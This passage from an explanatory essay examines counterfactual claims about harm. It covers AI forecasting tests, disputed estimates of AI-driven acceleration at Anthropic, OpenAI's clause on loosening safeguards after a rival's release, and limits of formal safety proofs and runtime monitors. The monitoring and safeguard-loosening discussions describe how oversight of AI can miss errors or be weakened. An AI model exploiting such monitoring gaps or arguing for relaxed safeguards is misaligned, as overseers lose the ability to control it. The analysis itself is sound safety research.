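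The researchers scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The best single system, which used Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.131. They also built a stronger reference forecaster, which scored 0.119 on a slightly smaller set of questions.

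Expert human forecasters then read 130 of the Opus system's forecasts. About half were its least accurate, and the rest were those on which it did worst compared with the reference forecaster. Including the second group guards against hindsight bias, because another forecaster had done better without knowing the outcome. The experts found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24 of the 130, counting only errors that the system repeated when the researchers ran it again. Apart from mistakes in forecasting technique, most of the errors involved misjudging whether political and business leaders would do what they had said or misunderstanding their main incentives.

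One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a national strike of at least a week. Their union had just begun a two-week warning strike, and its president promised that the next phase would be total. The Opus system put the chance at 72%, and 75% on a second run. It had read his statement that the union would first meet to decide, but left that condition out of its final reasoning. The reference forecaster gave 30%, citing negotiators' progress on five of seven demands, the union's usual practice of giving the government several weeks after it suspends a strike, and the approaching Christmas closure of universities. The union suspended the strike after nine days and later signed an agreement with a 40% pay rise.

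The opposite mistake is also possible. In 2025, Brazil's lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on a recycling and reuse bill but had not yet held it. The Opus system put the chance of the house approving the bill by the end of the year at 30%, the reference forecaster put it at 70%, and the house approved it.

The 24 errors don't show how often forecasts in general are wrong, because they come from the system's worst results, and the experts thought even most of those were of high quality. Newer models may also do better. But the kind of error matters for claims about harm. Suppose someone claims that a legislature would have passed a stricter law if a company had delayed its product, because the majority leader had promised one. A simulator that treats such promises as reliable will predict a law that would never have passed, and so report harm that didn't occur. One that relies on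 the legislature's past inaction may miss real harm.

Another of their results shows why agreement between simulations is poor evidence. Liptay and colleagues picked 200 questions that had proved difficult for a different model and ran the Opus system eight times on each. All eight runs were on the right side of 50% for 36 questions and on the wrong side for 89. Some of those 89 outcomes may have been surprises that no forecaster could have expected. Even so, if an analyst simulated a legislature eight times and got the same vote each time, the agreement would be better evidence that the simulator is consistent than that the legislature would have voted that way.

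All of these questions were also about events that later either happened or didn't. None was about what a leader would have done if someone else had acted differently, because no one could have scored the answers.

### Games in place of history

One way to score answers about what would have happened is to use a computer game, where a player can go back to a saved position, change one thing and play on. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, used this idea in Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS), a programme it announced in August 2017. Analysts who review an intelligence failure often conclude that a different method would have prevented it, and other analysts then learn that method as best practice. According to IARPA (2017), hardly any research had measured whether such conclusions were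 accurate.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who took part in the programme, gives a political example in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American conservatives said that Ronald Reagan had won the Cold War, while liberals said that the Soviet economy would have failed anyway. Both claims depend on how the 1980s would have gone under other presidents, though few of the people making them noticed this. The programme used the strategy game Civilization 5, in which rival civilisations trade, expand and fight. The game resembles history in that it is complicated, involves chance, and lets early events shape later ones, but it also lets the organisers find out what would have happened after a different decision, such as whether the Incas and the Swedes would have gone to war.

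IARPA reports that hundreds of people made predictions about such simulations and that the programme helped analysts give correct answers about how history would have differed, but it gives no supporting figures. *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* (McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes a five-stage procedure that one team adapted to five sets of challenges. The team's analysts gathered evidence and worked out several possible paths before settling on a forecast.

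The most specific published results come from a poster about a counterfactual forecasting competition that IARPA funded, probably as part of the same programme. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, put participants into teams of three. Each person trained for an hour on one of five simulations, which included the board game Stratego and a model of street traffic, and for three hours on a method of analysis. Each team then spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions about three altered scenarios. Members wrote down what might cause the outcome and made a first forecast, then discussed their disagreements and revised it.

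Widmer and colleagues compared ways to combine the three members' forecasts. Including each person's first forecast as well as the revised one worked best, lowering the error by 0.0066 compared with weighting every member equally. Giving extra weight to people who had predicted the *factual* outcomes well raised the error by 0.0019. This fits the earlier point that accuracy about what happened is weak evidence of accuracy about what would have happened otherwise. But the differences are tiny, and the poster gives no margin of error. It also doesn't report the teams' overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether any of the methods was good.

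### Language models in forked worlds

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies the same idea to language models, using Freeciv, an open game modelled on the Civilization series. A forecaster gets a report on a game after 60 turns, with about 300 lines of tables and events and a set of maps. It then answers questions about seven later points in the game, from turn 90 to turn 270. For example, it might predict whether one civilisation will have more than 25 cities by turn 240, or how much gold another will hold.

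The program can also copy a saved game at turn 60, change something and let the altered copy run. In separate tests, Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic and gave it 500 extra gold. They then checked two forecasts against the altered world, one made by a model that had been told about the change and one made by a model that had not. Nine language models from 2025 all forecast more accurately on average when told about the change. The improvement ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

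These gains are modest, and some may have needed little foresight, since a forecaster can add 500 to a treasury without knowing how its owner will spend it. A smaller test with another model, Claude Opus 4.5, went worse. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the original questions and 0.165 when the wording mentioned a change that made no difference. With the real change of government, it was 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model reacted to the change itself and not just to the word "if". They describe both experiments as demonstrations, too small for firm conclusions about how well models reason about interventions.

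Forecasts of the unaltered games got worse with distance:

| | 30 turns ahead | 210 turns ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score on yes-or-no questions | 0.205 | 0.264 |
| Average error on questions about quantities, as a share of a fixed range | 0.134 | 0.639 |

The Brier score was worst at 150 turns, when it reached 0.287. For most of the later game, the nine models together did no better than a forecaster who always said 50%. They had understood the reports, since they answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly. They also underestimated how likely disasters were. By the last two dates, about half of all treasuries had fallen below a level that the forecaster had given them only a 10% chance of falling to. A year of running a bakery differs from 210 turns of Freeciv, but this is the pattern to expect when small errors about each step build up, as in the simulation lemma.

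Tetlock calls it a "leap of faith" to assume that people who learn to reason well about simulated worlds will do better in the real one. Lee and colleagues offer some evidence for language models. Across 30 models, the ranking on yes-or-no questions about the games had a correlation of 0.43 with the ranking on a benchmark of real events, and 0.63 for the nearest date. These results are encouraging for ordinary forecasts, but the real benchmark contains no counterfactual questions with known answers, so it can't be used to test whether skill at predicting altered games carries over to counterfactuals about real history.

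Freeciv also leaves out much of what makes people hard to predict. Its computer players follow fixed rules, so they don't read each other's intentions, learn that a policy has changed, or bluff as a union leader might. Lee and colleagues warn that skill against such opponents may not carry over to opponents who adapt. A game with language models as players could be more realistic, but someone would still have to show that they respond as real people do.

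### Another run, or the same history

Even in a game, there are two ways to replay a decision. One is to restore the saved position, change the decision and draw the random events again. The other is to keep every random event from the original game and change only the decision and its consequences. Only the second matches the bakery owner's question.

A single battle shows the difference. A city without walls falls if a die shows 1, 2 or 3. With walls, it has only a one-in-six chance of falling. The player built no walls and lost the city. Would walls have saved it? The answer depends on how the programmer wrote the rule for a city with walls:

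| Rule with walls | Share of fresh runs in which the city falls | Chance that walls would have saved the city that fell |
|---|---|---|
| It falls if the same die shows 1 | 1 in 6 | 2 in 3 |
| It falls if the same die shows 6 | 1 in 6 | certain |
| It falls if a second, separate die shows 1 | 1 in 6 | 5 in 6 |

Under the first rule, the city fell on a 1, 2 or 3, and walls would have helped on a 2 or a 3. Under the second rule, walls would have helped on all three. The middle column is identical for all three programs, so we couldn't distinguish them with any number of fresh runs. Cornish and colleagues would call each program an interventionally correct twin of the others. The two rates at which the city falls give bounds of two thirds and 1 on the probability of necessity, and the first two programs lie exactly at those bounds.

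Someone with the code and a log of the dice rolls could check whether walls would have made a difference. If the game used the first rule and the die showed 1, walls would have made no difference. This check follows Pearl's procedure of abduction, action and prediction, except that the log replaces abduction.

Repeating a whole game in this way is harder than repeating a single battle. A program takes its random numbers from a list, which is determined by a starting number called the *seed*. The same seed gives the same list, but the change may alter how the program uses it. If building the wall uses one extra number, every later event gets the number that originally went to the event after it, and a storm may now sink a different fleet. To hold luck fixed, the programmer has to attach each number to a particular event. Some events, such as a new war, may happen only in the altered game,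 and somebody has to decide what luck to give them.

Lee and colleagues propose running each starting position many times with different seeds and comparing forecasts with how often each outcome occurs. This would be fairer to forecasters than a single run, since a 70% forecast can be excellent even if the event doesn't happen. It would also measure an action's average effect from a given position more accurately, but it would not show what the action would have done in the game that somebody actually played.

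For the bakery, the two methods would use different evidence. A simulator that restarts on the day of the refusal uses only what people knew that day and generates the rest of the year at random, so the oven breaks in some runs but not others. An investigator who wants to reconstruct the owner's own year should also use later events, such as a breakdown in June, unless the refusal caused them. She can't use the simulator to determine which events the refusal caused unless its equations already contain the right answer.

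## Counterfactual claims in AI developers' safety reports

AI companies already publish counterfactual claims, and outsiders seldom see the data behind them. Some of these claims are about how fast a company would be improving its models without help from AI. Others are about how much risk a company would add by loosening its safeguards after a competitor released something dangerous.

### The pace of a company without AI

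Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September, contains a claim of the first kind. Anthropic reports that, by its own measures, AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the speed of the company's model development. In July, Anthropic had also judged that Claude Opus 5 was below its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". Crossing that threshold would be a warning sign, because faster progress leaves less time to deal with each new risk.

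The claim is about the ratio of the company's present pace to the pace it would have now if its staff had no AI. Anthropic can estimate its present pace from how fast its new models' scores rise on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Nobody can observe the pace without AI, so analysts start from the company's pace in an earlier period and try to allow for whatever else has changed.

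METR assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models, with staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main results. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

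These figures don't clearly contradict the system card. If the pace of research has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would be 1.2. AI would then have made research about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2), which is below the card's figure of 2. If the pace has instead risen from 1 to 3 and AI's share is the same, the pace without its contribution would be 1.4, and AI would have made research about 2.1 times as fast (3/1.4), which is above the card's figure.

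Researchers were already using AI in the earlier period. If it was making research 20% faster then, the present pace without any AI would be 1.2/1.2, or 1, and the effect of AI would be exactly 2. So the central estimates are below the threshold if the baseline is the AI of 2024 and 2025, but could reach it if the baseline is no AI.

The ratio's numerator is also uncertain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI) that the Opus 5.5 card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and that the later Haiku 5.5 card put it at about 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to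 2.9.

Including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are. The other companies don't show what Anthropic would have done without AI, because they use AI too. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caveat to all these figures, which is that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and much research is messier.

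### Compute that AI made worth buying

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power that goes into training models, had not caused the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to a different input, the compute that researchers use to test their ideas. He borrows a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

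software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes both human and AI work. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after accounting for growth in R&D compute.

A statement that AI caused 80% of an acceleration has no exact meaning until someone says how to divide the gains that AI and other inputs produce jointly. Suppose AI doubles research labour and the company also doubles its R&D compute, so the pace of progress doubles. Without the extra labour, progress would drop from 2 to 1.37 times the original pace, which removes 63% of the gain. Without the extra compute, it would drop to 1.46 times, which removes 54%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because each input makes the other more useful.

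Tadepalli also gives a reason to think that AI caused some of the growth in compute. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Without AI, it might not have bought that extra compute. If so, AI's effect in the simple case is the full doubling, rather than the factor of 2/1.37, or about 1.5, that we get by holding compute at its actual level.

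Compute should count towards the system card's claim if Anthropic bought it because of AI, just as the flour supplier's reaction counted towards the effect of the bank's refusal, but not if Anthropic would have bought it anyway. Tadepalli's narrower figure suits the separate question of whether regulators could slow progress by restricting R&D compute.

### A share of the work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company published in September 2026, measures how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings that Anthropic made with its own models. That may be a good measure of how far people have handed over the work. It doesn't show how fast the work would have gone without Claude, as three invented companies illustrate:

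| | Share of work that AI leads | Pace compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI instantly finishes work that used to take 26% of the time, and the rest takes as long as before | 26% | 1.35 times |
| AI does 26% of the work as fast as the people it replaces, who then have nothing to do | 26% | unchanged |
| AI leads nothing, but helps everybody work twice as fast | 0% | 2 times |

The first company's gain is 1/(1 − 0.26). This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, under which the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit because people now have to review far more code than before.

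Anthropic as a whole may be closer to the third company. Its staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. If so, a measure of the work that Claude leads misses most of the current speedup. Benjamin Todd, a commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. Even if he is right, the change in the pace of research will need a separate estimate.

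The company's staff gave much larger figures when asked directly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort. Programmers in METR's earlier trial had also misjudged AI's effect on their work. Even if every answer were right, the company's overall progress might not rise twelvefold, because it still has to wait for experiments to finish.

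### What outsiders could check

In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic adds that external testing was "consistent with" its conclusion about acceleration. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and the firm Frontier Design among the testers. METR had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

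Tests like these can refute a claim that a model can't do a certain kind of work, but they measure neither part of the ratio. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed it off. "Consistent with" therefore fairly describes weak support. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz had complained about the July card, saying that models had outgrown the autonomy tests and left Anthropic to rely on impressions.

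METR has been more critical when reviewing Anthropic's broader risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model had too small a sample, and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. For the review, Anthropic had given METR a private supplement with some results of its monitoring for acceleration.

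In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

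Readers can do little to resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, replied in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to its policy.

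McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary and as a way to avoid giving other developers "a roadmap" to go faster. The second reason is another counterfactual claim, about what rivals would do with the evidence. It is plausible, but nobody can assess it properly without seeing what Anthropic removed.

### When a competitor goes first

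A developer's safeguards can also depend on its rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI announced a revision of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks from its models. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for models that fall under the EU's AI Act, keeps the older framework in use alongside it. OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment, and they differ a good deal in how well anyone could check them afterwards:

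| What OpenAI would do | Could someone later show that it had failed? |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the risk landscape has really changed | Partly, by testing the rival's system and its safeguards |
| Acknowledge the adjustment publicly | Yes |
| Assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | Only in some cases |
| Keep its own safeguards at a more protective level | Yes, if testers can examine both systems |

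The third condition compares two futures in which the rival has already released its system, one where OpenAI relaxes its requirements and one where it keeps them. Suppose 100 people would use OpenAI's model to prepare an attack if OpenAI relaxed its requirements, and the rival's model is just as useful to them. If 90 of them would otherwise use the rival's model, relaxing the requirements adds 10 attackers. But if keeping the requirements would shame the rival into fixing its system, perhaps only 20 would find help elsewhere, and relaxing them adds 80. The assessment therefore depends both on what the rival has already done and on a prediction of how the rival, regulators and other developers would respond to OpenAI's choice.

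A good safety record afterwards would be only weak evidence that relaxing the safeguards had not increased the risk. If relaxing them doubled the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1% to 2%, the chance of ten years without one would fall only from 90% to 82%. If an attack did happen and investigators found that the attacker had used OpenAI's model, they would still have to work out whether he would have succeeded with the rival's.

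Part of the assessment can still be tested. If OpenAI's relaxed model gave novices much more help with a dangerous task than the rival's did, the claim that attackers could get the same help elsewhere would be false. Testers could check this before the adjustment by giving both systems the same task. Similar results would not show how the rival would have behaved if OpenAI had not made the adjustment.

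Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revised framework singled out this clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent review, says more generally that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Developers could enter a downward spiral, each loosening its safeguards because another has, and each able to say truthfully that its own step added little risk. The two lenders who both refused the bakery could say much the same. OpenAI's fourth condition offers some protection, assuming it means safeguards stricter than the rival's. Two developers can't both be stricter than each other, so they couldn't keep undercutting each other if both kept to the condition. But the condition doesn't restrain a rival that has made no such promise.

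According to The Next Web, Anthropic also argues that a pause by one developer alone would only change who leads. It therefore proposes a system that would let several developers slow down together and verify that the others had done so. Whether its prediction is right depends on the length of the pause and the size of the lead. A company six months ahead that paused for three months would still lead if its rivals carried on at the same pace. Outsiders can't easily measure the lead, since by METR's account Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October that it had not released.

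The prediction also assumes that rivals would carry on. In September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown, according to The Indian Express. Their support doesn't show what they would have done if Anthropic alone had stopped. Anthropic could test the prediction by stopping, since everyone could then see whether a rival overtook it, but the prediction stays untested as long as the company acts on it and keeps going.

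## What a formal proof establishes when harm is comparative

Some researchers want developers to prove that an AI system is safe, rather than rely on tests and their own judgement. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% a decade. Testers can't show that they have found every fault in an AI system.

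### Three parts and a certificate

The proposal adds three components to the AI system:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions change the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification in the modelled world, and issues a certificate if it does.

Let π be the *policy*, the rule by which the system chooses its actions, and let *m* be the world model. The specification ψ gives each pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of causing a certain harm. If the limit is 1%, the certificate establishes that

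ψ(π, m) ≤ 0.01.

A formal proof about comparative harm is a theorem about a policy and a model, and it stays true whatever happens to real people. It supports conclusions about them only if the model is good enough. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. They count it as an advantage that regulators can see and challenge the assumptions.

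That requirement is harder to meet when a specification compares outcomes with a baseline, because the model must also cover the effects of actions the system never takes.

### A specification for the bank

Suppose a regulator wants the bank's system to refuse a loan only when the refusal is unlikely to harm the applicant. If *x* is everything the system knows about the bakery, the specification could be

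P(Y(renew) = 1 and Y(refuse) = 0 | x; m) ≤ 0.2.

The left-hand side is the model's probability of single-case harm, and it is the product of two terms:

P(Y(refuse) = 0 | x; m) × P(Y(renew) = 1 | Y(refuse) = 0, x; m)

The first term is the share of such bakeries that close after a refusal, which the bank can check against its records. The second is the share of those closed bakeries that a renewal would have saved. Nobody can check this share by observing the deployed system, because the bank never sees a renewal for a bakery it refused. In the earlier lottery, for example, the second term could be anything from 0.2 to 1.

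*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* formally defines a world model by the probabilities it gives for what happens next, for each state and action. Models A and B divide the lottery's bakeries into types differently but give the same probabilities of survival after each action. They therefore count as the same world model under this definition, even though refusal harms 10% of bakeries in one and 50% in the other. To certify a limit on single-case harm, a developer needs a more detailed model, such as a structural causal model. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this by letting specifications include counterfactual queries, but data may not determine the extra detail in such a model.

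The regulator could instead limit the drop in the chance of survival:

P(Y(renew) = 1 | x; m) − P(Y(refuse) = 1 | x; m) ≤ 0.2

We can check both terms of this version with a randomised trial. If the deployed system refuses every bakery of this kind, we still can't check the first term from its records.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup if events don't fit the model. This is sensible, but the monitor records only what follows the actions the system takes. It would not have detected the error in the earlier model, which was nearly right about bakeries whose loans were refused but badly wrong about those whose loans were renewed. They also suggest certifying a system for a short period and then verifying it again. That works less well for loans, because a refusal in January may not close a bakery until November, so a four-week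 certificate would cover hardly any of the harm.

### Allowing for a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − e)^n. A comparison needs the model to be right in both branches, with the AI's action and without it, so if *e* is 1% and each branch has 50 weekly steps, this lower bound is only 37%. Nobody can measure *e* directly in the branch that didn't happen, so it is safer to build the uncertainty into the model.

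One way to model other people is to list what they might do, without giving probabilities, and require the verifier to show that the specification holds for every possibility on the list. Computer scientists call this *nondeterminism*. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for human behaviour because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both highly accurate and easy to inspect. A nondeterministic model is a *sound over-approximation* if it includes everything that could happen, even if it also includes much that could not.

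If the model allows everyone to do anything, it includes a year in which the bakery would certainly survive with a renewal and certainly close without one. The verifier then has to reject every refusal to renew. It also has to reject a renewal at half the sum, because the bakery might need the other half to survive. Only a full renewal passes, since an action can't do harm compared with itself. The bank would have a valid proof that its system does no harm compared with renewal, but the system would have to renew every loan.

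A less extreme method is to allow a limited set of models and take the worst case among them. In the earlier example, the bakery needed its landlord, its main customer and a potential rival all to act in its favour, which had probability *s*. After a refusal it also needed another lender, with probability *q*, so the harm was *s*(1 − *q*). Suppose the bank can't choose between the model's figures and the true ones, and allows anything in between:

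| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Others act in the bakery's favour (*s*) | 0.448 | 0.648 |
| Another lender steps in (*q*) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Harm from refusal | 0.448 × 0.3 = 0.134 | 0.648 × 0.5 = 0.324 |

With a limit of 0.2, refusal is ruled out because its worst-case harm exceeds the limit, even though its true harm is only 0.134. Staying safe whichever model is right can mean ruling out actions whose true harm is within the limit.

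The calculation also assumes that *s* is the same in both branches. If a refusal can make the landlord less patient, the verifier has to combine the best case after a renewal with the worst case after a refusal. The harm could then be as high as 0.648 − 0.448 × 0.5 = 0.424.

More evidence can help, but a cautious rule may stop the bank from collecting it. A bank that has to renew every loan will learn that *s* is 0.448. The worst case then falls to 0.448 × 0.5 = 0.224, which is still over the limit. Because the bank never refuses anyone, it can't learn how often another lender would step in, so the ban on refusals stays in place.

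### When no action passes

As long as renewal is the only baseline, the worst case always leaves the bank at least one permitted action. This changes if the specification uses more than one baseline. Some loans ruin the businesses that take them, so the regulator might forbid the bank to harm an owner by renewing, compared with refusing, as well as the other way round. The trial with survival rates of 60% and 50% is compatible with both of these models:

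| | Harm in model A | Harm in model B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing, compared with renewing | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Renewing, compared with refusing | 0% | 40% | 40% |

If the limit is 20%, both actions are allowed under model A, but neither is allowed in the worst case. The bank can't satisfy the rule unless the limit is at least 40%. A larger lottery wouldn't help, and neither would making no decision, since failing to renew a loan is a refusal.

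Rules can also conflict when there is no doubt about the model. On the street with two bakeries, renewing one loan raised that bakery's chance of survival by 30 percentage points and lowered its neighbour's by the same amount. If the bank may not lower either bakery's chance by more than 20 points compared with the decision best for that bakery, it can neither renew the loan nor refuse it. Better evidence won't resolve this, because the owners' interests conflict.

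### Weighting models by the evidence

A developer can also use Bayes' theorem to weight each model by how well it fits the data. Dalrymple and colleagues describe ways to approximate this, since the exact calculation usually takes too much computing. But averaging the harm over all the models can hide a serious danger. If refusal is certain to ruin the bakery in a model with a probability of 1%, that model adds only one percentage point to the average probability of ruin.

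Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious method in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They search for hypotheses that are plausible given the data but assign a relatively high probability of harm to the proposed action, and use these to bound the risk under the unknown true hypothesis.

A short argument shows how such a bound can work. Suppose the true model is among those considered, with a probability of *w* before the data arrive. Let *L* be the probability it gave to the data that arrived, and let *wᵢ* and *Lᵢ* be the corresponding figures for model *i*. By Bayes' theorem, the true model's new probability *p* satisfies

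1/p = Σ (wᵢ/w) × (Lᵢ/L).

When the true model generates the data, each ratio *Lᵢ*/*L* is at most 1 on average, so 1/*p* is at most 1/*w* on average. A positive quantity exceeds 20 times its average at most one time in 20, so *p* falls below *w*/20 with probability at most 5%. An analyst can therefore discard every model whose probability has fallen below a twentieth of its starting value, with at most a 5% risk of discarding the true one, and take the worst case among the rest.

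How much this helps depends on what the data can distinguish. Here each pair of models starts with equal probabilities:

| Evidence | Harm in the two models | Odds between them | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 refused bakeries, of which 31 survive | 0.324 and 0.134 | 1.04 to 1 | 0.324 |
| 100 bakeries renewed by lottery, of which 45 survive | 0.324 and 0.134 | about 3,400 to 1 | 0.134 |
| A lottery of any size | 0.5 (model B) and 0.1 (model A) | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |

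As before, the refused bakeries hardly help distinguish the first pair of models. A hundred renewals are enough to discard the model that overstates the harm, and the bank may then refuse. But no lottery can change the odds between models A and B, so if an analyst averaged them, her starting probabilities would determine the answer however much data she collected. She would get a harm of 30% if she began with equal probabilities, and 10.4% if she gave model B only a 1% chance.

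The argument also fails if the true model isn't among those considered. A landlord might respond to a refusal in a way that nobody thought to include.

### Whether a model can cover human behaviour

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can produce a sound over-approximation of human behaviour that is also useful. A model that certainly includes everything people might do will include disasters after almost any action, as with the bakery. A narrower model may give a useful limit, but someone must show that real people will stay within it. No one can show this from records, for the same reason that no one can use them to certify a simulator. Critics also ask how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology. They complain that advocates use simple, closed settings to argue that the method is feasible, but powerful general systems to argue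 that it is important.

Advocates reply that a model can be sound without being precise. For example, an engineer might prove that a machine stays below 50 degrees without predicting its exact temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that these are at least explicit in a world model. This is a fair reply to people who prefer informal testing, but an assumption about how a landlord would behave can still be false when it is explicit.

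They also argue that if AI systems can become dangerous by carrying out complicated plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That doesn't seem to follow, because a planner needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong. A planner can also do well without knowing what would have happened in a particular past case. Under both Model A and Model B, renewal is the better choice for a bank that wants as many bakeries as possible to survive, so the bank can choose well without knowing which model is true.

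Many advocates consider the method unsuitable for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do, and better suited to power grids, supply chains and critical software. It may also work where individual behaviour averages out. A bank with 100,000 loans might predict quite accurately how many landlords will raise the rent, and so limit the total number of closures. But this wouldn't settle one owner's case, because models A and B predict the same totals.

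Several of the tasks that Dalrymple and colleagues consider promising also do not require knowing the missing outcome. One is building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which an inspector can check without knowing what customers would have done with a different machine. Another is translating software into a new programming language and proving that the new program does the same as the old. This specification compares the result with a baseline, but anyone can run both programs on the same input, whereas only one version of the bakery's year ever happens.

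### A limit on harm from restricted choices

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) gives a guarantee about comparative harm in a setting where much is known about what would have happened without the system. A person has to identify what is in a picture by choosing from a shortlist of labels, called a *prediction set*, that the system gives her. Shortlists can make people more accurate on average, but they harm someone who would have been right on her own and is wrong with the system.

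If the shortlist omits the correct label, a person who would have been right alone is certain to be wrong, and we don't need a model of her psychology to show this. Harm is harder to establish when the shortlist includes the correct label, because it might still lead her to a different answer. Straitouri and colleagues rule out this possibility by assuming *counterfactual monotonicity*, which means that if a person would choose correctly from a longer list, she would also choose correctly from a shorter one that still contains the right label. Under this assumption, the harm is the share of cases in which people would be right alone and the shortlist omits the correct label.

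The designers can count such cases before they deploy anything, using pictures that people have already labelled without help. Suppose they have *n* examples that they didn't use to train the system, and a given length of shortlist would have caused harm in *k* of them. They accept that length if

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the harm they are willing to allow. With 999 examples and a limit of 5%, they can accept up to 49 harmful cases. The theorem guarantees that the probability of harm in the next case is then at most α, averaged over the possible sets of examples. It assumes that all the cases come independently from the same unchanging source.

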